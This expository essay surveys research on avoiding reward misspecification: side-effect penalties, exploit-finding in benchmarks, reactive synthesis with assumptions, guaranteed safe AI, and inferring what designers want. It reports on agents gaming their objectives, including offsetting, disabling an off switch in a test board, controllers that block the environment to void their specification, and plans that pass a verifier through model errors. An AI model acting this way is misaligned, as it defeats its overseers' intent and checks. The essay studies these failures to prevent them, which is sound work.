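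Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward r at each step:

total reward = r − β × d(c; b).

Here c is the current state, b is a *baseline* state to compare it with, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the agent breaks a vase if that saves it a step. The penalty should make it walk around the vase but still let it break eggs when its task is to make an omelette, because it can't get the large reward for the omelette any other way.

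A simple choice for d is the difficulty of getting back from c to b. But this gives the same maximum penalty for anything irreversible, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d(c; b) = (1/n) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0).

The sum runs over all n states s. R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. It is the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps taken to get from x to s. If γ is 1, R is the best possible chance of ever reaching s.

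Suppose a room has 100 possible states, and the agent could reach all of them from the baseline. If it pushes a box into a corner, where the box is stuck forever, it loses access to 40 of them, and d is 0.4. If it pushes the box to the right, it loses access to only 2, and d is 0.02. With β at 10, the corner costs 4 points and the push to the right costs 0.2, so a detour that costs 2 points is worth taking. (These numbers are invented.)

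### Compared with what?

The designer still has to choose the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tried three: the starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start, and the state if it had done nothing on only its last step. They tested these on small game boards with a hidden score that was 1 for the best behavior and 0 for the unwanted behavior. The table shows the results for relative reachability with γ at 0.99, where "high" means close to 1.

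| Board | No penalty | Starting state | Nothing since the start | Nothing on the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 | High | High | High |
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | High | High |
| Vase | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |

On the sushi board, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for changes from the starting state takes the dish off the belt to prevent the meal. An agent with no penalty usually leaves the dish alone.

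On the vase board, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase now counts as a change. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*.

Comparing only the last step avoids both problems. But the researchers chose β separately for each board by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best hidden score. Outside an experiment, a designer usually has no hidden score.

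### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Relative reachability treats every state as equally worth reaching, and computing it for all pairs of states is impractical in a large environment. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduces *attainable utility preservation*, which measures a change by its effect on the agent's ability to achieve a set of extra goals. Spilling paint in a factory makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer intended. An agent that avoids such changes may therefore protect the right goal without knowing what it is.

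Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total discounted reward the agent could expect from extra goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s),

where R is the reward for the task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

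Suppose there are three extra goals, worth 10, 6 and 4 if the agent does nothing, and 10, 3 and 4 if it pushes a crate into a corner. The penalty is 3 and the scale is 20. With λ at 0.67, the paper's default, the push reduces the agent's reward by 0.67 × 3/20, or about 0.1.

Turner and colleagues generated the extra goals at random and tested the method on five small boards.

| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
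|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling its own off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Turner and colleagues normally used 30 extra goals, but found that five were enough. The version of relative reachability they tested failed the vase board because it compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted. It failed the off-switch board because it penalized only losses of options, and an agent that disables its off switch gains options. The new method also penalizes gains, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that this can discourage useful changes. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five boards if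 it used their baseline and penalized gains.

### From dozens of states to billions

The boards have only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbors it has. An agent moves around the grid and earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells, but not for sparing the fragile green patterns in its way.

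In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained one agent with the penalty and one without. They measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where the cells would have been without the agent.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 27.8% | Higher |
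| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |

The penalty reduced the damage on every task but did not fully prevent it on any. The researchers also tried a cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. With this penalty, the agent did less damage on two of the tasks but earned less reward. On the task where cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward.

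The results are limited in other ways. The researchers tested the agents on the same levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase when the training levels were more varied. The penalty also can't undo mistakes the agent makes while it is still learning.

### What do the penalties take for granted?

A side-effect penalty relies on unstated assumptions of its own, such as the assumption that doing nothing is a sensible baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that an AI that does nothing while driving on a highway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues add that on a winding road, an agent judged against this baseline wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would also spill in the crash caused by doing nothing.

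Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to represent safe behavior. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead says it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent isn't responsible for outcomes it didn't cause. But that paper takes the baseline as given and notes that the right choice may not be obvious in many settings.

Even the last-step baseline can give the agent the wrong incentive. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, but one we want. Lindner and colleagues consider the problem unsolved.

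The choice of extra goals also matters. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues used a single extra goal, based on a neural network that compressed each view of the game into one number. A random formula used in its place did little to reduce side effects on three of the four tasks. Using four or eight extra goals made the results worse, although more goals had helped on the small boards. This surprised the researchers, and they couldn't fully explain it.

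Penalizing all change also makes sense only if the world is already roughly how people want it. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may pick a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. A stronger penalty wouldn't help, because the AI would keep preferring the toxic reaction until the penalty was strong enough to make it shut down the plant. To fix this, the designer would have to list which kinds of waste are harmful, and she had hoped to avoid writing that kind of list.

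The strength of the penalty, λ, is hard to set even when these assumptions hold. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range may be so narrow that the designer misses it, and the agent goes from doing nothing to being unsafe. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving when λ was too high. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the method to language-model agents by automatically adjusting λ after each good or bad outcome. This requires a person or system that can recognize the bad outcomes.

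Finally, many exploits have no side effects to penalize. For example, a humanoid that glides along on its hips doesn't change the floor. Side-effect penalties can protect things the designer left out of the reward, but they don't correct a reward that is given for the wrong thing.

### When are patches enough?

Patches work best when the domain is small enough to search thoroughly. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for exploits in the tests used to measure AI agents, patches them, and searches again. In four sets of tests without fatal design flaws, repeating this cycle cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to below 10 percent. For two of the sets, which cover web browsing and desktop software, the share reached zero within three rounds.

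Repeated searches matter because one exploit can hide others. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) describes a search for unfair ways to score in the ice-hockey video game NHL26. All 20 runs of an ordinary learning algorithm ended with one of two shots. To find others, a tester would first have had to improve the goalie.

Xiaomi followed a similar procedure before training its latest model on coding tasks. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a separate AI agent attacked the training environments, the developers closed the leaks it found, and they repeated this until it found no more. A more capable model might still find exploits that this agent missed, so the developers also monitored the training itself.

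Adding a rule after each failure also works only if the failures do little harm. When Sims's creatures fell over instead of walking, he lost some computing time and could change the scoring. A factory robot that breaks expensive equipment has done its damage before anyone can correct its reward. Turner and colleagues designed their penalty to keep such mistakes reversible until the designer can fix the reward. Even then, the designer has to notice the mistake, and the score may not reveal it.

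## Can the assumptions be stated formally and enforced?

A designer can add a patch only after seeing a failure. Aircraft engineers try to write down their design's assumptions about the world beforehand. Some researchers go further and give the written assumptions to a program, which builds a controller that provably does its job whenever the assumptions hold.

### What a specification leaves to the world

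Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that works out what a system is for. In "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson separate three kinds of statement. A requirement R is something the customer wants to be true in the world. A specification S describes what the machine will do. Domain knowledge K describes how the world behaves whether or not anyone builds the machine. The designer has to show that

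K and S together imply R.

A machine can meet its specification and still not do what the customer requires if K, the set of assumptions about the environment, is false. Zave writes that for requirements the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing."

For the walking robot, the requirement R is that the robot walks across the room, and the specification S is that it moves forward as fast as it can. The domain knowledge K must include the claim that walking is the robot's fastest way to move forward. An implicit assumption is any part of K, such as this claim, that nobody wrote down.

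### The aircraft that had half landed

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) explains how the aircraft's systems determined that it was on the ground.

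The A320 slows down with wheel brakes, spoilers (panels that rise from the wings) and thrust reversers on the engines. The spoilers could rise only if each main landing gear carried a load of at least 6,300 kilograms, which compressed its shock absorber, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers could work only if both shock absorbers were compressed. The crew could not override either rule.

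These rules relied on the domain knowledge that an aircraft on the runway presses down on both legs or spins the wheels on both sides. In Warsaw the crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and came in about 20 knots faster than usual. They also banked to the right to counter a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 meters along the runway, but the left gear did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 meters. The spoilers and reversers started to work only then, with 1,275 meters of runway left.

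A rough calculation shows what the delay cost. The aircraft first touched the ground at 170 knots, or 87.5 meters per second, and the report gives an average deceleration of 2.1 meters per second squared once it was braking. Stopping from that speed takes

87.5² / (2 × 2.1) ≈ 1,820 meters,

so an aircraft that had braked this hard from the first contact would have stopped about 200 meters before the end of the runway. It might not have managed that, because its weight was not yet fully on its wheels and the tires were probably sliding on water.

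The reason the wheel brakes were delayed is less clear. According to one passage of the report, they depended on the wheels reaching 72 knots and began to work about four seconds after the left gear touched down. According to another, this condition did not apply to the brakes, which had a different speed threshold.

The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. The tailwind was well above the aircraft's limit of 10 knots, and the pilots could still have broken off the landing. But the commission also found that the design of the braking systems had contributed, and it asked the manufacturer to look into an emergency override. The spoilers and reversers had met their specification, so the failure was in K.

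An assumption can be reliable enough for ordinary engineering but useless against an optimizer. An airline might accept an assumption that fails on one landing in a million, since the weather doesn't depend on which cases the engineers overlooked. But a system that can make the assumption fail, and that earns more reward when it fails, may make it fail on every run.

### If the environment does A, the system does G

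In *reactive synthesis*, a designer writes down assumptions A about the environment and guarantees G that the system must keep. A program then searches for a controller that makes

A → G

true however the environment behaves. The arrow means "if A, then G". The formula is false in only one case, when A holds and G fails.

The general form of this problem can take an impractical amount of computation, so many researchers use a simpler class called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, give its winning condition as

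(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ).

GF p means that p happens infinitely often, and ∧ means "and". So if the environment keeps doing each thing on the left, the system must keep doing each thing on the right. A full specification can also include safety conditions, which forbid certain moves.

Each yes-or-no fact added to the model doubles the number of states, and the effort grows at most with the square of that number. Adding ten facts therefore multiplies the states by about a thousand and the effort by up to a million.

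### The robot that stood by the door

Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, describe a flaw in this approach with a robot that has to patrol two rooms joined by a door. The designer makes two assumptions about the door:

- It never opens while the robot is standing close to it on the inside.
- It is open again and again.

The guarantee is that the robot visits both rooms again and again. Both assumptions seem reasonable. Without the second, the task would be impossible because the door might stay shut forever.

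Suppose the robot walks up to the closed door and stays there. If the door remains shut, the second assumption is false, and if it opens, the first is false. Either way A is false, so A → G is true, and the robot has satisfied its specification without patrolling the rooms.

GR(1) tools use a slightly stricter form of implication, in which the system may not break one of its safety conditions before the environment has broken one of its own. This rules out some tricks, but standing still remains allowed because it breaks none of the robot's safety conditions.

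Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, give the example of a football coach who promises to win a match provided that none of his players gets injured. He can keep his promise by winning, or by injuring a player himself in the last few minutes.

The designer in this case has listed her assumptions, which is more than most reward designers do. But she wrote them as the left side of an implication, so the controller can also satisfy the specification by making one of them false. This resembles an exploit in reinforcement learning, except that the assumption is stated.

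### Why the search finds the blocked door

Ehlers and colleagues trace the robot's unhelpful behavior to the standard algorithm, which starts from positions where the system has already won and works backwards, adding positions from which the system can reach them. A position where the environment has no legal move left counts as won from the start, so the algorithm may find a route there before it finds one to the real goal. The algorithm also lets the system wait for the environment to keep an assumption, such as that a door will open, even when the robot is blocking the door.

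Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, tested controllers in a set of mazes. A robot had to keep visiting its goal cells while sharing a narrow passage with a moving obstacle, which the designer assumed would keep visiting its own goal cells. In the smallest maze, the standard controller waited for the obstacle to leave, then parked the robot permanently on one of the obstacle's goal cells.

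The standard algorithm produced a blocking controller for every maze. The table compares these controllers with those from the researchers' algorithm, which leave the obstacle able to reach its goals. A controller's size is its number of internal states.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Blocking controller | Controller that doesn't block |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 second | 46 states, under 1 second |
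| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 second | 1,401 states, 8 seconds |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 second | 14,259 states, 32 seconds |

A controller that blocks its neighbor needs far fewer states than one that works around it, much as flipping a brick was easier for Popov and colleagues' arm than stacking one. When Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle move faster and jump over the robot, blocking became impossible, and the standard algorithm produced controllers that performed the intended task.

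### Assumptions that the system can't break

One solution is to accept only assumptions that the system cannot break. Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli discussed the problem in 2010, and researchers call a specification *well-separated* if the system can't win by forcing the environment to violate its assumptions. In *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018), Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues argue similarly that an assumption is meaningful only if the environment has a way to fulfill it whatever the agent does.

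Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, built a tool that checks for the problem and finds a *core*, a minimal set of assumptions that causes it. For the patrolling robot, the core contains both assumptions about the door, because with only the first, the door can stay shut without violating any assumption, and with only the second, it can open in spite of the robot. They tested 79 specifications and found that the flaw was common. People who write formal specifications think about assumptions as part of their work, so this result suggests that care alone may not be enough.

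The designer then has to repair the specification. She could assume instead that, again and again, the door is open or the robot is standing next to it. The robot could no longer break the assumption by waiting there, so it would have to patrol. But Ehlers and colleagues warn that such exceptions can be numerous and hard to find, and that having to add them all would defeat the purpose of synthesis. The designer would be patching again, although she would have a tool to detect when a patch is missing.

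A rule against breakable assumptions can also exclude useful ones. Bloem and colleagues call it "rather strong" to require that the environment be able to satisfy its assumptions whatever the system does. A robot that shares a corridor with people can nearly always get in their way, so it could break any useful assumption about where they will walk.

### Controllers that leave the environment a chance

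Another approach keeps the assumptions unchanged but changes what counts as a solution. Ehlers and colleagues require a controller to be *cooperative*, meaning that at every moment some possible future must remain in which the environment satisfies all the assumptions and the system therefore meets its guarantees. The robot may stand by the door for a while, but it can't stay there forever.

The cooperative method takes more computation than the standard one. On a 32-by-32-cell maze with a door and a moving obstacle, the standard method used about 28 seconds and 205 megabytes of memory, while the cooperative method used about 464 seconds and 590 megabytes. Some specifications also have no cooperative solution, for example when the environment can trap itself whatever the system does.

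Majumdar and colleagues impose much the same condition, which they call *non-conflictingness*. Their algorithm has the same worst-case complexity as the standard one, but it was about ten times slower on the first set of mazes. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, also synthesize systems that never prevent the environment from keeping an assumption, even when they could. The paper adds faster ways to detect specifications that give systems this ability.

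Majumdar and colleagues point out that their condition itself depends on an implicit assumption that the environment is "maximally flexible". The controller has to leave the obstacle a path to its goal, but the obstacle may not be able to use that path. For example, an obstacle that is a robot and has to go back to recharge its battery first will be stuck if the controller has closed the way back. The controller is still correct according to the model, because the model doesn't include batteries.

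### What should happen when an assumption fails anyway?

An assumption can also fail without the system causing it. The formula A → G then requires nothing more of the controller. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, the controller can serve none of them and still satisfy its specification.

They therefore set four goals for a good system. It should be correct, meaning that it keeps its guarantees when the assumptions hold. It shouldn't be lazy, meaning that it does as well as it can when the assumptions fail. It should never give up on a guarantee just because it couldn't keep it in the worst case. And it should cooperate, by letting the environment satisfy the assumptions. The table shows how they rate some of the methods they reviewed.

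| Method | Correct | Not lazy | Never gives up | Cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard A → G | Yes | No | No | No |
| Robust synthesis, which limits the damage when an assumption fails | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Best-effort strategies for situations the system can't be sure of winning | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Handing control to a person | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Assume-guarantee synthesis, which plans for both sides | Yes | No | No | Yes |
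| Assuming that the other parties act rationally | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |

None of the methods met all four goals, and Bloem and colleagues suspect that no perfect solution exists, because the right one may depend on the application. Each method also has a drawback. Robust synthesis requires the designer to choose a measure of how badly an assumption has failed. Assume-guarantee synthesis has no solution for some pairs of goals that two components could achieve together. Handing over control works only if a person is available and gets the warning in time.

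That last method shows that writing assumptions down makes it possible to monitor them. The controller compares the environment's behavior with the moves that could defeat the controller, and alerts the operator several steps before a failure becomes possible.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed *guaranteed safe AI*, which would apply this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

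This is close to Zave and Jackson's scheme. The world model is K, the safety specification is R, and the AI's behavior takes the place of S. Under the proposal, the designer would have to write K down, where others could inspect and argue about it.

Unlike testing and patching, a proof also covers every situation in the model, including those nobody thought to try. Even a more capable AI can't find an exception to a valid proof, as long as the world behaves as modeled.

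A proof about a system's behavior applies to the real world only if the model it uses is accurate. An engineer in the early 1990s could have validly proved that an A320's spoilers rise on every landing, using a model in which every landing compresses both shock absorbers. The aircraft would still have run off the runway in Warsaw. A capable AI could make such failures more likely than the weather does, because theorems on imperfect world models show that nearly any error in a model can make a worse policy look better. An AI that searches for high-scoring plans among those that pass the verifier may find plans that pass only because the model is wrong.

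A designer can make the model more cautious by assuming less. For example, she can drop the assumption that a landing compresses both shock absorbers, and require a proof that covers every combination of compressed and uncompressed ones. If each of 20 such facts can be true or false, the proof has to cover about a million combinations. A more cautious model also restricts the AI more, because fewer plans are provably safe when more can go wrong. In the extreme case, where the model rules out nothing, the verifier can't approve any plan.

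Formal proof looks most promising where the environment is narrow and engineers already understand it well. To prove that a coding agent can't write to the file containing its tests, engineers need a model of the computer's file permissions. That model would be much easier to check than the model of human readers they would need to prove that the agent's advice won't harm anyone.

### Does writing assumptions down reveal the missing ones?

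Trying to synthesize a controller from a formal specification can reveal some unstated assumptions. If the designer of a patrolling robot forgets to assume that a door keeps opening, the synthesis program reports that no controller exists. It can also produce a *counter-strategy*, a way for the environment to defeat every controller, which here is to keep the door shut. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, report that first drafts of specifications often have no solution, often because assumptions are missing. Their method adds assumptions automatically until a controller exists, but someone still has to check that those assumptions are true of the real environment.

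This works because the program searches for the worst thing the environment could do. If the Airbus engineers had given such a program separate variables for each leg's load, each side's wheel speed and whether the aircraft was on the runway, with no constraints linking them, it would have produced a landing like the one in Warsaw without any information about crosswinds.

But the program raises an alarm only when a missing assumption makes the task impossible. It doesn't flag an overlooked option that makes the task easier, like the bridge in McCarthy's puzzle. Suppose the patrolling robot is strong enough to break through the wall between the rooms, but the designer's model contains no way through it. The program wouldn't warn her. If she added a way through, the program would find a controller more easily and still wouldn't warn her, unless she had also specified that walls should stay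 intact.

Automatic tools for choosing assumptions have the same limit. *Static Analysis Under Non-Deterministic Program Assumptions* (2026) describes a method for finding the assumptions a program relies on. The programmer marks the code with assertions, which are statements that should be true at particular points. For each assertion, the method finds the sets of assumptions that would prove it, then looks for one set that would prove every assertion. Suppose the candidates are a, b and c. If either a alone or b and c together would prove one assertion, but only b and c together would prove another, the method chooses b and c.

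The method can also help expose false assumptions, since a contradiction between an assumption and what the program can do may point to a bug. But it chooses from a finite list of candidates that the user supplies, which helps make the problem manageable. If the program also relies on some condition d that isn't on the list, the method can't suggest it.

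## Can the system infer what the designer assumed?

A synthesis program can only use the assumptions and options that the designer puts into its model. Other researchers want the system to infer what she left out. It would treat her reward function as one clue to the intended objective, along with others such as the state of the room she puts it in.

### Reading a reward as a clue

The designer in the lava example tested her reward only on grass and dirt. *Inverse Reward Design* proposes that the robot treat her reward as good evidence of what she wants in that training environment, but poor evidence about anything the environment didn't contain.

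To make this precise, suppose each route ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as its number of steps and of grass cells. The reward for a route is a weighted sum of these features, w·φ(ξ). The designer's real weights are w\*, but she writes down proxy weights ŵ. Let φ̂ be the average features of the routes she expects the robot to take in the training environment M if it follows ŵ. The method assumes that

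P(ŵ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̂).

So she is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good results in M by her own standards. The number β measures how good she is at choosing such proxies. At β = 0 she picks one at random, and as β grows she becomes almost certain to pick the best one.

Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible set of real weights w:

P(w\* = w | ŵ, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̂) / Z(w).

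P(w) is the *prior*, the probability the robot gave to w before it saw the proxy. The result on the left is the *posterior*. Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ) over every proxy the designer could have written, where φ is the features each proxy would produce. Without Z(w), the robot would favor weights under which every proxy scores well.

In an example with invented numbers, the training map has two routes to the target, one of 6 steps with 4 on grass and one of 8 steps entirely on dirt. The robot loses 1 point per step. It assigns equal probability to losing another 2 points for each grass cell and to losing nothing extra. The grass route then scores −14 or −6, and the dirt route scores −8 either way.

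Suppose the designer could have written only two proxies, one for each route, and she chose the one that leads to the dirt route. With β at 1, the probability of that choice is

- e⁻⁸ / (e⁻⁸ + e⁻¹⁴) ≈ 0.998 if grass costs 2 points
- e⁻⁸ / (e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.12 if grass costs nothing.

The robot's confidence that grass is costly rises from 50 to about 89 percent.

### Why the robot avoids lava

Neither route crosses lava, so the formula always multiplies the weight on lava by zero, and every possible value of that weight explains the designer's proxy equally well. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot is exactly as uncertain about the weight on lava after reading the proxy as before.

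Suppose the prior gives equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and 10. On a new map, the robot can take a 4-step shortcut with one lava cell or an 8-step detour on dirt.

| Weight on lava | Value of the shortcut | Value of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| 10 | 6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |

A robot that maximizes average reward still drives through the lava, so uncertainty alone does not protect it. The method therefore adds *risk-averse planning*, in which the robot chooses the route with the better worst case. The worst case is −14 for the shortcut and −8 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

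### How well did it work?

The researchers tested the method on grid maps they called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. They measured how often the robot drove onto lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava. Robots that used the method reliably avoided lava, but robots that took the proxy literally did not.

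A second version imitated reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, so a reward based on either would have worked equally well. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. A robot that took its reward literally could head for the lava. With the method, the robot couldn't tell which sensor the designer meant to rely on, so it went to a target that both sensors recognized.

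The harder versions had no lava feature. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, and the researchers fitted the proxy to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The method worked about as well as before. It did worse when they first trained a classifier to label every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target. The assumption that only three types of terrain exist was then built into the classifier, and the inference started from the classifier's output.

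The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because Z(w) covers every proxy the designer could have written and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one. The researchers tried two approximations. The first uses only a random sample of proxies. In the second, the robot infers the designer's reward as if she had demonstrated β good routes with average features φ̂. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Both approximations still require the robot to solve planning problems exactly, which is impractical in complex environments.

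Risk-averse planning worked better when the robot considered the worst case separately at each step instead of once for the whole route. The robot also needed a baseline to compare routes with. If the baseline is its starting position, the robot tends to stay there when it is very unsure. Typical behavior in training worked best as a baseline, perhaps because the test maps resembled the training maps.

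### What does inverse reward design take for granted?

The robot has to know which environment the designer had in mind, and its list of possible rewards must include one that is roughly right. If the robot recorded each cell only as amounts of red, green and blue, a weighted sum of the three would probably not express what the designer wants. The method also uses a simple model of her mistakes, which doesn't account for a designer who repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake.

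The method also makes the robot miss some opportunities. *Inverse Reward Design* points out that a risk-averse robot will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, because it saw neither in training. It predicts that the robot will have to ask the designer about such things.

I think a more serious problem arises when the exploit is already available in training, as the lagoon in CoastRunners was. If the boat calculated φ̂ from its actual behavior in training, it would infer that the designers wanted it to drive in circles. By the method's definition, φ̂ should instead describe the behavior the designers *expected*. But then someone has to specify that the designers expected the boat to race, which is the assumption they left unstated.

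### The unbroken vase

A robot can also look for clues in its surroundings. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that people have usually been acting in a place before a robot arrives, so the place is already largely the way they want it. In their example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been avoiding it.

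Suppose Alice can cross the room by two equally short paths, one of which goes through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase and chooses at random, it has a 1 in 32 chance of surviving five crossings. If she does care, it will almost certainly survive. So the intact vase is about 32 times as likely if she cares. A carpet on the path tells the robot much less, because it looks the same whether or not she minds walking on it. (The numbers are invented.)

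In general, the robot looks for the weights w that make the observed state s₀ most likely:

P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(h, s₀ | w),

where the sum covers every history h of Alice's actions that could have ended in s₀. The robot then adds the inferred reward to a multiple of the one Alice specified.

Shah and colleagues compared this with taking the specified reward literally, penalizing every change, and relative reachability, the side-effect penalty from Krakovna and colleagues.

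| What the robot should do | Literal reward | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on its way to a door | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Harvest apples without instructions | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Put batteries in the train, with a reward for keeping it running | Passed | Partly | Partly | Passed |
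| Put batteries in the train, without that reward | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

The robot with a penalty for any change immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. Both penalties also discouraged using up a battery, although Alice wanted the train to run. The robot that used inference started with one of two batteries gone and the train still running, and inferred from this that Alice was willing to use batteries to keep the train running.

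The inference failed in the last row because Alice had no reason to approach the vase, so it would be intact whether or not she cared about it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered histories in which she would have passed the vase, and it then avoided breaking the vase.

The robot also has to estimate how long Alice has been acting. If it thinks she has taken only one or two steps, it learns little. If it thinks she had 100 steps and picked only two apples, it concludes that she doesn't much want apples.

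The method assumes that the robot knows how its environment works and has a hand-written list of the features that might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed these requirements by using neural networks to learn the features and reconstruct the past. In MuJoCo simulations, the system learned to reproduce a specific skill from a single state.

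People's past actions don't reveal all their preferences. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air, which we need but didn't put there. Past actions also don't reveal what people would think of a new option. A system can infer from the state of a room that Alice avoids vases, but not what she would think of a simulator error that nobody has ever used.

### Can behavior reveal what someone wants?

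Both methods infer what a person wants from something she did, so they need a model of how well she pursues what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this model can't be inferred from behavior alone.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns it into behavior. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. Her policy π is the result:

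π = p(R).

For any policy π and any reward R, some planner satisfies this equation. For example, Alice's careful walk around the vase has at least three explanations:

- She wants the vase intact and plans well.
- She wants it broken and always chooses the worst action for achieving that.
- She wants nothing in particular and is only following a habit.

All three predict the same behavior. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the proof holds even if the robot knows what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the robot does, it can't rule out a reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

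We would normally reject the second explanation as far-fetched and prefer a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, a sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple, because negating both the planner and the reward turns one into the other. Explanations based on pure habit are among the simplest.

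They also argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is more complicated than these. It would have to specify each human bias precisely, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Inference may still be possible. People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would let a system infer the rest.

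Inverse reward design already assumes that β is positive. If we set β to −1 in the grass example, the designer prefers proxies that lead to bad results. The same choice of the dirt route would then make the robot more than 99 percent sure that grass carries no penalty. Few people would object to assuming that designers do better than this.

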